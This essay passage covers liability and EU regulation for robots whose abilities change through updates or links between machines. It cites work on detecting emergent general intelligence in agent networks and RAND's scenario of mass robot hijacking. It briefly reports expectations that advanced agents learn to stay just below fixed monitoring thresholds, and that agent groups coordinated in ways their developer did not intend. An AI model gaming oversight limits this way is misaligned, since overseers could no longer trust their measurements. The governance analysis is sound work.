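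Criminal law is based on individual guilt, so it is hard to apply when harm results from many reasonable-looking decisions. Civil claims for compensation suit these cases better. A negligence claim depends on whether somebody took too little care, which could include an owner who removed the guards in reliance on a brochure. A defective product claim can concern the whole machine, so the injured person need not show which engineer made a mistake.

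The European Union's new Product Liability Directive suits composites well in several ways. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Both the manufacturer of the whole machine and the maker of a defective component can be liable. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it if the claimant shows that it is likely.

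A robot that tells an unconscious man that the car park is closed may be working as its maker described. If so, the mistake was made by whoever used it in place of a guard. To establish that, a court needs the sales claims, the instructions, the staffing plan and a log of what each component passed on and what each person approved.

Responsibility is harder to assign in war. A commander who knowingly sends a drone to attack civilians is responsible in the ordinary way. If he sends it against soldiers and it kills a farmer carrying a shovel, he may have intended no crime, and the programmers may not have known where the drone would be used. The state can still owe reparation for a breach of the law, but a prosecutor would have to show what the commander knew about the drone's limits when he launched it.

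## What follows when generality goes unnoticed

People can also underestimate a robot by treating it as a collection of narrow tools after the whole system has become capable of more. Suppose the patrol robot has permission to open the car park's gate. The owner agreed to this because the behaviour tree used the permission only to let in a parcel van at six every morning, but the permission itself was not limited to that use. If a more general program takes control of the robot, it can open the gate at any hour and for any reason, for example because a man at the intercom claims to be a fire inspector. He could not have persuaded the old robot to open it, because none of its components processed speech.

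The error can also waste a useful ability. If the new program can recognise an injury, but the guard still assumes every alert is about a loiterer, the man with the head injury waits as long for help as before.

### A new orchestrator in the same body

Generality could go unnoticed if it arrives in a software update. A manufacturer could replace a robot's behaviour tree with a language model but leave its wheels, camera, loudspeaker, detector and route planner unchanged. The detector and route planner would still pass the same tests, and only the way the robot chooses what to do next would differ. The Butter-Bench results showed that this difference can matter a great deal.

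The engineers know that the robot's new abilities come from the language model. The owner, the insurer and the inspector are likely to miss the change, and their paperwork still describes a machine with five branches. An update can also reach every robot of the same model at once, so faulty behaviour in the new orchestrator could appear in hundreds of car parks at the same time.

### Links between approved machines

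Connecting machines that inspectors approved separately can also change the whole system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical hospital. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest a dose of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. System D allocates beds, partly based on C's output.

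The maker of A then releases a routine update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores B and C receive now mean something different from the scores their makers tested them on, so C may miss a patient who is getting worse, even though nobody has changed C. This is a new risk rather than a new ability, but anyone who checks the four systems separately could miss either.

Ten machines can form 1,013 different groups of two or more (2¹⁰ − 10 − 1), and an inspector can't easily tell in advance which groups would do anything interesting.

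### How anyone would notice

Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed the patchwork hypothesis, warn that people may not immediately recognise a general system that forms spontaneously in a network of agents. Unlike a single new model, which a company can test before release, a network may have no release date and no clear moment when it becomes general.

They suggest watching the network for several signs:

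- The most capable groups of agents complete increasingly complex tasks.
- New collaborations produce new kinds of ability at a faster rate.
- Some agents settle into a stable cluster that exchanges a lot of information, which the researchers call an "intelligence core".
- Problem-solving ability jumps suddenly, especially if the agents are also gathering resources and coordinating more closely.

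If generality builds up gradually, there may be no threshold to detect, so they also recommend tracking the trend. They expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed limit, so they want some measurements kept secret and changed over time. Agents that copy themselves or create other agents would make tracking even harder.

Tomašev and colleagues' main criterion, solving tasks that no single member can, is easy to meet. A patrol robot and a gate meet it when they admit a parcel van together, because neither can do so alone. Whether a network counts as general therefore depends almost entirely on how many subjects it can do this across, and the researchers do not specify how many are enough. Somebody also has to see the whole network to recognise its generality, but the companies that supply the car park's robot, gate and lift may each have only their own logs.

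*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions for economies of AI agents, similarly points out that checking every agent against its rules does not guarantee that the agents will behave well together. It lists the detection of early AGI as something its framework still needs.

Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can record and restrict the messages between agents, whereas the inner workings of one large model are hard to interpret.

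All of this is hypothetical. Nobody has reported general intelligence arising from a group of narrow systems, and Tomašev and colleagues say their framework is meant for a future large-scale network, not today's agents. In 2026, groups of AI agents coordinated in ways their developer had not intended. This is evidence that groups can surprise their makers, but because those agents were already general models, it is not evidence that narrow parts can become general.

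### RAND's warning about capable robots

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a RAND paper on robots and AGI, is mainly about what an attacker could do with machines that people already trust. It argues that a single software update or hack could one day put millions of robots under an enemy's control. It compares a compromised robot to an insider, because the robot is already in the building. In its worst case, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while other vehicles block the roads to keep emergency services out.

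The scenario is imaginary, and the paper does not estimate how likely it is. It also says that experts disagree about when AGI might arrive. Some of the danger does not require AGI, since a hijacked drone with very simple software can crash into a crowd. General intelligence would matter more for coordinating many different machines and handling problems during the attack.

Vermeer and colleagues advise manufacturers to favour specialised robots and leave out anything the job does not require, including spare computing power. A hacked robot vacuum can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They would allow robot vacuums in most homes and offices, but not in military command centres or the Oval Office. They would also ban the civilian sale of armed robots with general abilities and AGI.

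Other measures they offer for consideration include:

- Keep AGI out of the programs that control mobile robots, and use narrow AI there instead.
- Install updates only while the robot is at rest and wired to an authorised charging station.
- Block wireless signals except from authorised controllers.
- Limit speed, reach and strength to what the task needs.

These rules would make hijacking harder, but they are less useful when the manufacturer changes the orchestrator, because an authorised update would arrive through the authorised cable. A weak onboard computer is also only a partial safeguard, since a robot with a suitable wireless connection can take instructions from a language model in a distant data centre. A ban on AGI in controllers would run into the original problem of recognising AGI, because inspectors couldn't enforce the ban without doing so.

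Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities that make a robot dangerous in the wrong hands are largely the ones that make it worth buying. They think a government could adopt few, if any, comprehensive restrictions without some economic loss. Bans would also be hard to verify, and a company could satisfy the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose. They still want institutions in place early, because designs and standards are cheaper to change before millions of robots are in use.

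### What European law checks after a change

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Van der Zwaan (2026), of the company Solid Sands, explains that it extends machine safety rules to software-driven, autonomous and AI-enabled machines. Safety software sold separately counts as a component. Several machines count as one if they are arranged and controlled so that they work as an integral whole. A robot, a gate and a lift run by one program might therefore count as one machine, but might not if they were separate products that only exchanged messages.

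Manufacturers assess many machines themselves. The European Parliament lists six categories that need an outside assessor, including safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Nemko, a certification company, says the high-risk list also includes machinery with built-in AI that ensures safety functions. Whether AI triggers an outside assessment therefore depends on whether it performs a safety function. A language model that only plans a robot's patrol might not need one if a conventional sensor stops the wheels. The term "self-evolving" is also open to dispute, because most models stop learning once they are in use. Intertek (2025), a testing company, favours a reading based on a system's capabilities rather than only on when it learns.

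Under the old directive, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, there was considerable confusion about whether an upgraded machine needed a new CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules. The new regulation requires a fresh assessment after a "substantial modification", which has to meet all of these conditions:

1. Somebody changes the machine, physically or digitally, after its sale or first use.
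2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. The machine then needs either protective devices that require changes to its safety controls, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, except for private individuals who modify their own machines for their own use. Applied to the patrol robot, the definition would probably work like this:

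| Change | Could it make the robot more general? | Is a new assessment likely? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner adds a heavy camera mast, and the robot may now tip over on ramps | No | Yes, if it needs extra measures to stay upright |
| A contractor replaces the behaviour tree with a language model but keeps the speed limit and obstacle sensor | Yes | No, unless this creates a risk that calls for new protection |
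| The manufacturer installs a language model that it had planned from the start | Yes | No, because the change was part of the plan |
| The building manager lets the robot operate the gate and lift | Perhaps | Only if the link creates a risk that calls for new protection, such as a gate closing on someone |

Physical danger triggers a new assessment, so a robot can become much more general without one. That is reasonable for a law about machine safety, but a robot that lets a burglar through the gate does harm even if its moving parts pose no new danger.

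The 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act limits how far the Act can fill this gap for machinery. To avoid overlapping rules, it moved machines to a part of the Act where few provisions apply directly. EUROGIP, a French workplace-safety organisation, says manufacturers should in principle not need a separate AI Act assessment for their machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these have to apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation could therefore apply without them for about 18 months.

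Security drones largely fall under aviation law, and the Machinery Regulation also excludes machines specially designed for the police or military. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment, explains that the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

The AI Act can still apply to particular uses of a robot, such as identifying people by their faces. Its duties for listed high-risk uses begin on 2 December 2027. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the purpose the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the draft, a provider that presents a system as suitable for almost anything cannot avoid high-risk classification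 by excluding high-risk uses in the small print. This is a sensible rule against exaggerated marketing, but a provider will not describe an ability it has not noticed. The law firm Arthur Cox notes in *EU AI Act* (2026) that the draft guidelines also address complex or interconnected systems.

The AI Act may also require a new assessment when a system is substantially modified or given a new purpose that makes it high-risk. CERRE considers a supplier that replaces the general-purpose model inside an approved product with a newer one. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated it, so a provider can avoid later assessments by defining the first one broadly. An AI agent that starts doing high-risk work without being instructed to is harder to classify, because nobody has decided to change its purpose. In mid-2026 the Commission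 was still preparing guidelines on these questions.

### Guarding against both errors

Overestimating a machine's generality is by far the better-documented error. There are crash reports, experiments and cancelled contracts that show it, but no known case of unnoticed generality in a machine made of narrow parts. The lack of cases would be stronger evidence if owners regularly gave their machines unfamiliar tasks, but hardly any do. Still, there is little reason to expect unnoticed generality in a conventional robot with six rigidly connected parts.

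Some precautions are worth taking even if the second error is very unlikely. Suppose it costs €20,000 to test the whole robot on new tasks after an update, and that the test would reveal both kinds of problem. It is worthwhile if

p₁ × H₁ + p₂ × H₂ > 20,000

where p₁ is the chance that the robot has become worse at something people rely on, p₂ is the chance that it has gained an ability nobody allowed for, and H₁ and H₂ are the resulting losses in euros. If p₁ is 10 per cent and H₁ is €300,000, the first term is already €30,000. The owner can justify the test without any estimate of p₂, which is fortunate because nobody has a good one. A €20,000 precaution against unnoticed generality alone is harder to justify. If the loss would be €10 million, p₂ would have to exceed 0.2 per cent.

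Narrow permissions also help with both errors. If the gate's own controls accept the robot's command only at six in the morning, the robot cannot open it at midnight, whether it is confused or clever. An obstacle sensor that works independently of the orchestrator gives similar protection. With a log of every change of orchestrator and every new connection, the owner would know when to repeat the tests.

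Other precautions against one error make the other worse. Specialised robots limit the harm from unexpected abilities, but they can tell an unconscious man to leave the car park because they don't recognise that he is hurt. A language model might recognise this, but it would also bring the wider abilities that RAND wants to keep out of robot controllers. A remote operator can correct a robot's mistakes but needs a connection that an attacker might use.

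Restrictions on updates involve a similar trade-off, because they make it harder to replace the orchestrator without anyone noticing but can also delay repairs. After the death in Tempe, Uber needed to change how its software tracked people and when it braked. A long approval process would have left the old faults in any car still on the road.

Unnoticed generality also complicates staff training. A supervisor who has been taught that the robot is only a detector and some timers will rightly doubt its judgment, but she may dismiss the first sign that an update has changed what it can do. Telling her that it might be cleverer than it looks could bring back the overtrust that the training was meant to prevent. A dated list of the tests the robot has passed and failed, replaced after each update, would help her more.
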